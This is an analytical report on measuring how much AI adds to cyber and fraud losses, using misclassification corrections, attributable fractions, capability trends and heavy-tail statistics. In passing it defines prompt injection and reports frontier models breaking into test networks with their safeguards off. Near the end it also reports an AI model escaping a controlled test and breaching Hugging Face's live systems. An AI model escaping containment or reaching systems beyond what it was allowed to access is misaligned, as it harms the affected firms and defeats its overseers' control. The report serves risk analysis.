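Epidemiologists have a standard correction for unreliable tests, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain. Applied to the FBI's data, it needs two rates. The recognition rate is the share of complaints involving AI that get the label. The false-label rate is the share of complaints not involving AI that get it anyway. Together they determine the labelled share:

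> labelled share = true share × recognition rate + (1 − true share) × false-label rate

Solving for the true share gives:

> true share = (labelled share − false-label rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false-label rate)

Suppose the recognition rate is 20 percent and the false-label rate is 0.5 percent. The true share of complaints involving AI is then (2.217 − 0.5) ÷ (20 − 0.5) = 8.8 percent, or about 89,000 complaints. The label is on 17,765 of these and on 4,599 of the roughly 920,000 complaints that don't involve AI, which adds up to the FBI's 22,364.

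Other assumptions give very different results:

| True share of complaints involving AI | No false labels | 0.5% false-label rate | 2% false-label rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% recognition rate | 22% | 18% | 3% |
| 20% recognition rate | 11% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% recognition rate | 4% | 3% | 0.5% |

Even a small false-label rate matters because so many complaints could be falsely labeled. With a 20 percent recognition rate and a 2 percent false-label rate, nearly nine in ten AI labels would be wrong.

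All the rates in the table are assumptions, and the labelled share alone can't narrow them down much. A labelled share of 2.2 percent would result if every complaint involved AI but victims recognised it in only 2.2 percent of cases. It would also result if no complaint involved AI and 2.2 percent were falsely labelled.

The formula rules out some combinations, because the true share can't be below zero or above 100 percent. Only 0.4 percent of phishing complaints and 0.5 percent of business email compromise complaints have the AI label, so a 2 percent false-label rate can't apply to those crimes unless victims are less likely to mention AI when criminals have used it than when they haven't. Correcting each type of crime separately would be better than using one rate for all, but the FBI's breakdown by crime type includes only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints with the label.

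Investigators could replace these assumptions with evidence by examining random samples of labelled and unlabelled complaints. If 80% of the labelled sample and 7% of the unlabelled sample involved AI, the estimated share of all complaints involving AI would be 2.2% × 80% + 97.8% × 7% = 8.6%.

The samples would have to be large. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant survey participants. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people.

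The correction so far applies to the number of complaints. Correcting the $893 million requires the same two rates, measured as shares of money rather than of complaints. An analyst who assumed a 20 percent recognition rate and multiplied the $893 million by five would also be assuming no false labels and that victims recognised AI equally well in large and small frauds.

The rates may also differ between groups. Of complaints from people aged 60 or over, 1.6 percent have the AI label, compared with 2.7 percent of those from people aged 17 or younger. Criminals may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to recognise it.

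A change in the recognition rate can distort a trend, as can a change in the reporting probability. The FBI warns that AI-generated content is becoming harder to detect. If the true share of complaints involving AI doubled from 9 to 18 percent while the recognition rate halved from 20 to 10 percent, the share correctly labeled as involving AI would stay at 1.8 percent.

### How Resilience can report no AI losses

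Resilience states in its 2026 midyear report that its portfolio has had no losses that "can be attributed to AI". This is compatible with the report's statement that AI has made social engineering, Resilience's dominant source of losses, more convincing, and with its account of the fraud in which a finance chief wired money after hearing cloned voices in an online meeting.

Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) answers "Not yet, directly" to the question of whether AI has caused any losses this year. One reason is that Resilience sometimes defines such losses narrowly. Elsewhere, the report refers to losses from "AI-specific attack vectors", such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI system), exploitation of a model and misuse of AI agents. Voice cloning isn't on that list, because criminals use it to deceive a person.

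The voice-clone fraud also left no stolen money to count as a loss, because Resilience recovered all of it. But the deception worked. The criminals had trained their software on hours of public recordings of the chief executive and a lawyer, and the meeting had no video that could have exposed them.

If a victim notices a theft in time to recover all the money, a recorded loss of zero would mislead an analyst studying whether AI helps fraud succeed. The next victim may notice too late. PPC Land reports that the FBI's recovery team froze 58 percent of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts it pursued in 2025. It is better to record the amounts stolen and recovered separately, since AI may affect the theft, while recovery depends largely on how fast the victim and the bank react.

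Resilience may also be unable to tell whether criminals used AI. Claims Journal's *Cyber Claims Data Shows ‘New Economics’ of Cybercrime* (2026) covers a previous report in which the insurer found it difficult to attribute any given attack to AI but suggested that AI might explain why more phishing succeeded. If no losses are attributed to AI, investigators may have looked for it and found none, or they may have had no way of knowing. *Calculation of the disease burden associated with environmental chemical exposures* warns against a similar mistake in public health, which is to assume that a chemical causes no disease because data on it are lacking.

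Resilience also argues that its main losses came from human error and weak controls, and that none of them "needed AI to happen". In the voice-clone case, a call to the chief executive's known number would have stopped the payment. But Höfler explains that a loss can have several necessary causes. If the finance chief would have refused to pay without the cloned voices, and would also have refused after making the call, then the cloned voices and the failure to call each caused the whole loss. Adding the losses from each cause would count the same money twice. To calibrate a damage function, the analyst only has to estimate how much lower losses would have been without AI, and doesn't have to divide the blame among the causes.

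### Estimating AI's share without proving each case

An analyst can estimate how much of a group's losses AI caused without deciding any individual case. The attributable fraction is the share of losses from AI-assisted attacks that would not have occurred without AI:

> attributable fraction = 1 − 1 ÷ risk ratio

The risk ratio is the expected loss with AI divided by the expected loss without it. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms, the expected loss at capability level 2 was $60 million and the baseline was $10 million. The risk ratio is 6, so the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent, which is $50 million of the $60 million loss.

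This method can find an effect that no claims handler could prove. Suppose criminals call 1,000 companies with cloned voices and 90 of them pay, whereas only 60 would have paid after calls with ordinary voices. The risk ratio is 1.5 and the attributable fraction is one-third, so AI caused about 30 of the 90 losses. But the chance that AI caused a randomly chosen loss is only one in three, so a claims handler who attributed a loss to AI only when that was more likely than not would attribute none of the 90.

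Courts have used similar reasoning about disease. In *Epidemiological evidence in law*, Broadbent (2015) gives the example of smokers who are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. For a randomly chosen smoker with the disease, the probability that smoking caused it is at least 1 − 1/20, or 95 percent. Broadbent treats this as a minimum because smoking may also have caused cancer in people who would otherwise have got it from something else. A court might want to count those cases, but a damage function should leave out their equivalent, victims who would have lost the same money to an ordinary scam, because removing AI wouldn't have reduced their losses.

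A realistic risk ratio is hard to find. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, a human and an AI agent. The participants believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 percent and the human partners 18 percent, which gives a risk ratio of about 2.6 and an attributable fraction of 61 percent.

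These percentages represent about ten and four people. If the numbers had been eight and six, the attributable fraction would have been only 25 percent. The human partners had six hours of training and lacked a real scammer's experience. The AI and human partners recommended different apps, and nobody lost money. The experiment also compared AI with humans working alone, whereas the scammers in the interviews already used AI to help them write.

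AI's share of all losses is the attributable fraction multiplied by the share of losses that involved AI. *Childhood cancer and magnetic fields from high-voltage power lines* applies the same formula to leukaemia. If 8.8 percent of the FBI's complaints involved AI and the attributable fraction was 61 percent, AI caused 5.4 percent of the complaints. With a false-label rate of 2 percent instead of 0.5 percent, that figure would fall to 0.7 percent. Both figures are only illustrations, because the experiment covers one kind of scam and the FBI's complaints cover many kinds of crime.

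An experiment like this also measures only the chance that an attempt succeeds. If AI doubles the number of attempts and makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the number of losses triples and the attributable fraction is 67 percent. An analyst who looked only at the chance of success would get 33 percent.

Comparisons with real attacks have another weakness, because the attacks used as the baseline without AI may have involved it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared phishing emails written by language models with real ones. The models' emails scored 75 to 92 percent for personalisation and the real ones 8.6 percent, but some of the real emails from 2023 onwards may have been written with AI. Suppose 3 percent of AI-assisted emails succeed and 1 percent of others do. The true attributable fraction is then 67 percent. If half the baseline emails also used AI, their success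 rate would be 2 percent and the estimate would fall to 33 percent.

### What forensic evidence can establish

Investigating individual cases can improve these estimates by showing which losses involved AI. When an AI system fails or is attacked, the victim may hold the best evidence. Logs can record which version of the model was running, what information it received and what it did. In a prompt injection attack, the hidden instructions may still be in the email or document the system read.

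Attacks using AI are harder to investigate because most of the evidence is in the criminals' hands. Investigators could establish that a scammer wrote messages with a chatbot from an AI company's account records, a seized computer or insiders' testimony, but seldom from the messages alone. Recordings of calls are more useful. The FBI describes fake job applicants whose lip movements don't match their speech, or who cough without the cough showing on screen. Such flaws will probably become rarer as the software improves. In a survey by Verisk, 58 percent of insurers were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, but only 32 percent were very confident that they could identify deepfakes.

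Attacks that AI carries out by itself, which researchers documented in 2026, can leave clearer traces. According to Resilience, the evidence in one ransomware case included plain-language reasoning in the attack code and a failed login that the software fixed in 31 seconds.

A criminal's own account of an attack, including any claim to have used AI, is weak evidence. One criminal claimed to have broken into the customer database of an online retailer that Resilience insures. Investigators found that the criminal had only logged into customer accounts with passwords stolen elsewhere, then added old leaked data to make the breach look real.

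Proof that criminals used AI doesn't show that it made a difference. Resilience notes that attackers still get into companies with fake software updates and password reset emails, without deepfakes. If an attack began that way and the criminals used a chatbot only to write the ransom note, AI probably added little to the loss. The case that AI caused the loss is stronger if the fraud depended on something the criminals couldn't have done without AI, such as imitating a particular person's voice or chatting fluently in a language they don't speak. It is stronger still if the same group had tried the same fraud without AI and usually failed.

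Claims handlers could record this judgement as a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose an insurer has three claims of $1 million, $200,000 and $50,000, and the probabilities that AI caused the loss are 10, 40 and 90 percent. The expected loss caused by AI is $100,000 + $80,000 + $45,000 = $225,000. Counting only the claims with a probability above 50 percent would give $50,000.

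## Linking losses to AI capability over time

After estimating how much AI added to losses, an analyst matches those losses to a level of AI capability, usually by date alone. This is difficult because capability changes a lot within a year and many other things that affect losses have risen along with capability.

### A tenfold change within one policy

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year (12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.33 doublings).

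A one-year policy sold in January therefore covers losses from models whose horizons differ about tenfold. Insurers often group claims by the year the policies began. A policy sold on 31 December runs through most of the next year, so each group covers two years of losses, over which horizons change about a hundredfold.

Annual totals can hide how losses respond to a change this fast. Suppose losses are $1 million a month until models become good enough for a new kind of fraud, and $4 million a month from then on:

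| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly losses | $1 million | $1 million until August, then $4 million | $4 million |
| Annual losses | $12 million | $24 million | $48 million |

Monthly losses jumped once and then stayed flat while capability kept rising. The annual totals, however, double each year, so an analyst using only these totals would conclude that every tenfold rise in the horizon doubles losses and forecast $96 million for year 4.

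### Which model and which date

Suppose a company loses money in an AI-assisted attack on 1 December. The analyst could give the loss the capability of the strongest model in existence, the strongest model on public release, or the model that the attackers probably used. With invented lags, the three values differ almost fivefold:

| Model | Lag | Time horizon (strongest model = 100) |
|---|---|---|
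| Strongest in existence | None | 100 |
| Strongest on public release | 2 months | 68 |
| Attackers' probable model | 8 months | 21 |

The capability of the strongest model in existence is a suitable measure for accidents inside AI companies, because their staff use new models first. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the OpenAI model about a week before its launch. The capability of the strongest public model is a better measure for failures of businesses' own AI systems, although many businesses use something older or cheaper.

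For crime, the model the attackers probably used is the best choice but the hardest to identify. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found attackers using cheap open models, which anyone can download, and access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers with resold access might be hardly behind the leading models at all, while those using a cheap open model could be many months behind. Test scores can also overstate what criminals get from a public model, because testers often switch off the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests.

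A constant lag changes the estimated level of losses at a given capability but not how fast they appear to grow with capability, because it divides every capability value by the same number. If attackers cause $50 million of losses with models eight months old, an analyst who measures capability by the strongest model will attribute those losses to a horizon almost five times too long. A regulator would then underestimate the harm from giving criminals access to a model of any given strength.

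A changing lag also distorts the estimated growth rate. Suppose losses triple in a year in which the attackers' lag shrinks from 12 months to 4. The attackers' tools have advanced by 20 months of progress, so their horizon has grown 47-fold instead of tenfold. Losses have risen by 22 percent per doubling of the horizon, but an analyst who assumed a constant lag would get 39 percent.

A loss should be dated to when the AI contributed to it, for instance when criminals sent the fake message. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the dates in incident databases lag by a median of 117 days. The AI time horizon doubles in slightly less time than that, so using the database's date would make the assigned horizon about twice as long as it should be. For the quarter of incidents with a lag of more than 485 days, it would be over 20 times as long as it should be.

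### Choosing a capability measure

METR's horizon covers software tasks, which may be a poor guide to cyberattacks and a worse one to fraud. The AI Security Institute estimates a separate horizon for cybersecurity tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models have outpaced even that. Suppose losses doubled over a year:

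| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Rise in losses per doubling of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 23% |
| Institute, cybersecurity (February 2026) | 4.7 months | 6-fold | 31% |
| Institute, cybersecurity (November 2025) | 8 months | 3-fold | 59% |

The measured gain in capability from one model to the next also depends on the test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a relative gain of 350 percent. On hard challenges, it rose from 17 to 39 percent, a relative gain of about 130 percent. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, so those showed no gain.

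*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found evidence of this in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If losses barely rose over the first increase and climbed steeply over the second, this could be because AI improved much less in the first.

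The horizons of individual models are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, horizons would take 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

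The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. With a 10 percent error in the 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold a year. The shift in the horizons matters less for calibration, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the estimated rise in losses per doubling. Expert estimates tied to benchmark scores can also link capability to harm.

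### Why the AI Index counts fit almost anything

Stanford University's annual AI Index reports 149 AI incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) treat the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than they can make it safe. AI capability also rose over those years, but that is not enough reason to fit a damage function to the three counts.

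The counts grew by 56 percent and then by 55 percent, which is almost exactly constant growth. Any other series that grows at a constant rate fits them equally well. Here are four series with invented growth rates:

| Series | Growth per year | Rise in incidents per doubling of the series | Fitted counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | 300% | 25% | 149, 232, 362 |
| Use of AI | 100% | 56% | 149, 232, 362 |
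| Press articles about AI | 50% | 114% | 149, 232, 362 |
| Spending on defence | 20% | 441% | 149, 232, 362 |

Each fit misses the 2024 count by one incident. The last fit would mean that doubling the money spent on defence makes incidents more than five times as common. More likely, companies spend more because incidents are rising. A series doesn't have to grow at a constant rate to fit the counts well. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 account for 98 percent of the variation in the counts when both are on a logarithmic scale.

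Monthly counts would provide more data points, but they wouldn't help much if all four series rose every month. The analyst needs periods when the series move differently, such as a few months when press interest fades while capability keeps rising.

The three counts also come from different editions of the AI Index. They are based on the AI Incident Database, whose editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. If the 2024 count had grown from 233 to 260 by the time Stanford published the 2025 count, growth in 2025 would be 39 percent instead of 55 percent.

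Williams and Scurrell also cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89 percent in a year. The number of these attacks can rise even if the total number of attacks doesn't, because once a gang starts using AI, the count includes attacks it would have carried out anyway.

### Splitting a change in losses into its parts

A first step towards separating these causes is to find out which part of the loss changed:

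> change in losses = change in exposure × change in attempts × change in chance of success × change in loss per success

Claims data don't separate attempts from successes, but Resilience's figures allow a similar breakdown:

| | First half 2025 | First half 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | Not published | Not published | about × 1.47 |
| Claims per 100 policies | 33.7 | 45.9 | × 1.36 |
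| Share of claims with a loss | 7.3% | 3.4% | × 0.47 |
| Average loss on those claims | $784,000 | $470,000 | × 0.60 |
| Total losses | | | × 0.56 |

Losses per policy fell by 62 percent. If METR's time horizon rose tenfold over the same year, a simple fit would imply that a tenfold rise in capability cuts losses by that much. The same fit to the AI Index would imply that capability increases harm.

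Neither conclusion is justified, and breaking down the figures suggests other causes. Lawsuits over wrongful data collection, which have little to do with attackers' capability, grew from 7.3 to 16.7 percent of Resilience's claims and account for over 40 percent of the rise in claims per policy. The average loss fell because there were fewer large extortion demands and no claims for business interruption. Costs that come in later will also raise the 2026 figures.

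For accidents with a company's own AI, Srivastava and Sah use a different breakdown:

> expected loss per decision = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × loss when harm occurs

The middle term, the share of failures that cause harm, depends on how much the company has automated. In the paper's invented example, a lender's AI fails on 3 percent of applications, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. The expected loss per application is $225 if human reviewers catch 85 percent of the failures, but $1,275 if the lender automates almost everything and 85 percent get through.

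Now suppose a better model fails on only 1 percent of applications, and the lender trusts it enough to remove most of the human review. The expected loss is 1% × 85% × $50,000 = $425, which is 89 percent more than with the old model and reviewers in place. Companies are likely to remove checks as models improve, so an analyst who ignored automation would attribute the increase to the model when it came from removing the reviewers. Srivastava and Sah note that most incident databases, including the AI Incident Database, don't record how automated a system was.

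### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Some possible causes, such as press attention, are hard to measure. Srivastava and Sah recommend the E-value, which shows how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain away an apparent effect:

> E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose companies that use AI agents suffer losses twice as often as other companies. The risk ratio (RR) is then 2, and the E-value is 3.4. A hidden cause could explain the whole difference if it were at least 3.4 times as common among the companies with agents and made losses at least 3.4 times as likely. If one of these ratios is below 3.4, the other has to be higher to compensate.

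Company size could plausibly explain the difference. Coalition received 4.7 times as many claims per policy from its largest customers as from its smallest. Given that ratio, size could explain the whole difference only if large companies were at least 2.7 times as common among companies with agents as among those without, which an analyst could check.

The E-value is much less useful for trends. For the rise in the AI Index count from 2024 to 2025, the risk ratio is 1.55 and the E-value is 2.5. That E-value can overstate how robust the trend is, because some causes, such as a new contributor who submits hundreds of reports, are absent in one year and present throughout the next. Such a cause has the strongest possible link with the year, so it only has to raise the count by 55 percent to explain the whole increase.

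### Capable models and missing claims

AI systems now show abilities in tests that insurers haven't seen in their claims. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

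By December the AI Security Institute had a much better defended test network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

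AI models have also broken into real systems. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a controlled security test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Resilience calls this a containment failure with no malicious intent, but notes that the harm to Hugging Face was real. OpenAI says the model was not Astra. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

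Yet none of Resilience's claims from the first half of 2026 pointed to a fully automated attack, or to one that exploited a vulnerability a frontier model had discovered. In July, the OECD incident monitor's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* still listed AI-driven cyberattacks as a hazard because no major one had occurred. There are at least four possible reasons for this gap.

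Timing explains much of it. Resilience's claims cover January to June, before the Hugging Face breach and the November Zero Energy tests. At METR's doubling time, capability rose about fourfold between the middle of that period and the tests. Criminals also need time to obtain capable models, and victims need time to discover attacks and file claims.

Later reports from Britain fit this explanation. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November the NCSC's experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If delay is the main reason for the missing claims, they should start to appear in data for late 2026 and 2027.

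Defences may also be keeping losses down. The NCSC finds that current AI-driven attacks are easy to detect, and that standard precautions would prevent nearly all of them. Software companies have been fixing vulnerabilities at record rates. The share of Resilience's customers reporting backups that attackers can't alter rose from 79.9 to 85.2 percent in a year. If defences are the main reason, monitoring firms should see many more blocked attacks while claims stay flat. This protection may not last, since the NCSC warns that future attack tools could be harder to detect.

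Criminals may have little reason to attempt fully automated break-ins when tricking employees already pays well. The $168 cost is unlikely to deter them, since it is far less than a typical ransom. But in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. If so, AI would mostly add to familiar kinds of fraud, as Resilience believes it has so far.

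Finally, insurers may have paid for AI-driven attacks without recognising them. The NCSC reports that these attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, so a claims handler may see nothing unusual. Unrecognised attacks would still add to total claims, but Resilience's claims with a loss fell from about 2.5 to 1.6 per 100 policies in the year to the first half of 2026. Unless other losses fell even faster, AI-driven attacks were either few or replaced attacks that would have happened anyway.

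Delay is the best-supported explanation for the missing automated attacks, because the strongest models didn't exist when the claims arose. The low losses of early 2026 reflect the weaker models that criminals had at the time. An analyst who treated those losses as the harm to expect from GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore make the damage function far too low.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

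One way to separate capability from other trends is to compare crimes that AI helps a lot with crimes that it helps little. Suppose an insurer has these claims:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud (AI helps a lot) | 100 | 180 | × 1.8 |
| Cheque fraud (AI helps little) | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |

If impersonation fraud claims would also have grown by 20 percent without AI, they would have reached 120, so AI added 60. Growth in customers or reporting cancels out if it affects both crimes equally.

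This design assumes that the two crimes would have grown at the same rate without AI, and that criminals didn't switch between them. Suppose both would have grown by 60 percent, to 160 and 80, but AI led criminals to commit 20 impersonation frauds instead of 20 cheque frauds. The counts would be 180 and 60, as in the table, even though AI had not increased the total number of crimes.

The result also depends on which crimes the analyst picks. In Coalition's 2025 claims, business email compromise became more common and fraudulent transfers less common, although AI can help criminals with both. The analyst should therefore choose the crimes before looking at the claims.

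A second design compares losses just before and just after a model's release. It assumes that criminals start using the model soon after its release and that nothing else affecting losses changes at the same time. Both assumptions are doubtful. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If some criminals adopt a model within a month and others take half a year, the effects of the two releases will overlap.

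Small effects also take a long time to detect. Suppose an insurer receives 50 relevant claims a month and a release raises that number by 10 percent. To distinguish the rise from chance, the insurer would need about 840 claims from before the release, which would take 17 months to collect, and then nearly 17 months of claims from after it. In 17 months METR's horizon grows about 25-fold. Pooling claims from 20 insurers of the same size would cut each period to less than a month.

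Model withdrawals would be a stronger test, because few other causes of loss would reverse at the same moment. Williams and Scurrell mention that frontier models were deployed, suspended and redeployed in mid-2026. If a type of loss fell during a suspension and rose again afterwards, a steady trend in use or press attention couldn't explain it. The test assumes that criminals didn't switch to another model.

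Srivastava and Sah propose three designs for measuring the effect of automation. The first uses rules that require human review above a certain value. If a bank reviews every payment above $10,000, the analyst can compare losses on payments just below and just above that amount. The comparison assumes that the payments are otherwise alike, which may not hold if fraudsters ask for $9,900 to avoid review.

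The second approach uses differences in when governments require human oversight. The analyst compares the change in losses in places where a rule took effect early with the change in places where it took effect later, assuming that losses would otherwise have followed the same trend. A rule that also requires companies to report failures would bias the comparison by raising recorded losses.

Their third design uses an outside event that changes how much companies automate, such as a cloud AI service becoming available in a new country. The design assumes the service affects losses only through automation. That is questionable, because companies that use the service also depend on the same supplier, and one failure there could hurt them all.

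Srivastava and Sah leave the estimates to future work. They calculate that a study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm.

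## Estimating severe losses from few events

The largest losses matter most to a damage function, but even a long record contains only a handful of them. Analysts estimate how often still larger losses will occur by fitting a curve to the largest losses on record and extending it beyond them. With so little data, curves that fit about equally well can imply very different expected losses.

### How one loss can dominate an average

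*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) breaks down Advisen's cyber loss data by industry. The 668 losses in the information sector averaged $12 million, although half were below $38,000. A single loss of $5 billion made up 62 percent of the total. Without it, the average would have been $4.6 million.

Losses like these have a heavy tail, which means that larger losses become rarer only slowly. The simplest model is the Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that a loss already above a threshold also exceeds some larger amount:

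> P(X > x) = (u ÷ x)^α

Here X is the size of the loss, u is the threshold, x is the larger amount and α is the tail index. With an index of 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of losses above the threshold adds the same amount to the expected loss. Losses between $10 million and $100 million, for example, add as much as those between $1 million and $10 million. Each range adds 26 percent more than the one below it if the index is 0.9, and 60 percent less if the index is 1.4.

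The mean is therefore infinite if the index is 1 or less. If the index is above 1, the mean is αu ÷ (α − 1). The average of any actual record is finite, but if the underlying mean is infinite, that average keeps jumping as larger losses arrive.

For comparison, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) gives typical indices of 1.2 to 2 for windstorms and floods, 0.9 to 1.1 for earthquakes, and 2 to 4 for financial risks.

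### Fitting the losses above a threshold

The many small losses in a record reveal little about the few large ones, so analysts usually fit the tail separately. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies this. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which losses exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

> P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy ÷ β)^(−1/ξ)

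In this formula, y is an amount above the threshold, β sets the scale of the excess losses, and ξ is the shape, which equals 1 ÷ α for a heavy tail. Dacorogna and colleagues call ξ the tail index, so a higher tail index in their paper means more extreme losses. If β equals ξu, the formula reduces to the simple Pareto distribution.

The analyst first has to choose a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary losses, which don't follow the pattern of the tail, but not so high that the few remaining losses give a noisy estimate. Analysts commonly estimate the tail index at many thresholds and look for a range where it stays roughly constant.

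The usual estimate of the index is Hill's:

> 1 ÷ α̂ = [ln(X₁ ÷ u) + ln(X₂ ÷ u) + … + ln(Xₖ ÷ u)] ÷ k

Here α̂ is the estimated index, k is the number of losses above the threshold, X₁ to Xₖ are those losses, and ln is the natural logarithm. The standard error is about α̂ ÷ √k, which gives a 95 percent interval of α̂ ± 1.96 × α̂ ÷ √k.

Suppose an insurer had ten losses above $1 million in five years. In millions of dollars, they were 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1, 2.7, 3.6, 5.5, 10 and 19. Their natural logarithms add up to 11.11, so the average is 1.111 and the estimated tail index is 1 ÷ 1.111 = 0.9. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.34 to 1.46, so the mean loss could be finite or infinite.

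| Tail index | Mean loss above $1 million | Chance that such a loss exceeds $1 billion | Average time between losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | Infinite | 9.5% | 5 years |
| 0.9 | Infinite | 0.2% | 250 years |
| 1.4 | $3.5 million | 0.006% | 7,900 years |
| 1.46 | $3.2 million | 0.004% | 12,000 years |

If the estimate stayed at 0.9, the insurer would need more than 310 large losses before the interval excluded 1, which would take over 150 years at two large losses a year.

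The table also extends the curve to losses more than 50 times as large as any in the record, which is risky. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that, under a Pareto model, N observations generally can't give a reliable estimate of the average loss in the worst cases if those cases have a probability below some constant divided by N. Ten observations are far too few to estimate a one-in-a-thousand loss.

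One check for a bad fit is to plot the logarithm of each loss against the value expected for its rank. A Pareto tail produces a straight line, and a bend among the largest losses suggests that something limits their size.

Another check uses simulation. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) fit a power law (a curve with a Pareto tail) and measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions. They then generate artificial datasets from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each one and measure the gap again. The power law counts as plausible if more than 10 percent of the artificial datasets have a larger gap than the real one. With only ten losses, many wrong curves would pass, so the analyst should also test alternatives such as the lognormal distribution, which can look similar over the observed range but always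 has a finite mean.

### Whether cyber losses have a finite mean

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, concluded that cyber losses generally have infinite means. Dacorogna and colleagues found a finite mean for losses reported in complaints to the Gendarmerie Nationale, the French force that mostly polices rural areas and the outskirts of cities.

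| | Malavasi and colleagues | Dacorogna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Advisen, from news and official notices | Complaints to the French gendarmerie |
| Period | 2008 to 2020 | July 2015 to April 2019 |
| Losses used | 3,792 of 132,126 events | 60,985 of 208,037 complaints |
| Victims | Companies and other organisations | Mostly individuals |
| Threshold | None for 8 of 14 types of loss | €9,999 |
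| Estimated tail index | Mostly below 0.5 | 1.24 |

Both results are less certain than they look. Malavasi and colleagues calculated Hill estimates at a range of thresholds. For their main model, they used the lowest threshold at which a test didn't reject the generalised Pareto distribution. For most types of loss, this meant fitting the distribution to nearly every loss, so the resulting tail index may reflect the spread between small and medium losses more than the behaviour of the largest ones.

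Peters and colleagues, working with the same data, provide an extreme example. One of their fits for the information sector starts at the smallest recorded loss, $1, and gives a tail index of 0.09. With that index, about 8 percent of the 668 losses, or 55, should exceed $1 trillion. The largest recorded loss was $5 billion, so the estimate can't describe the tail.

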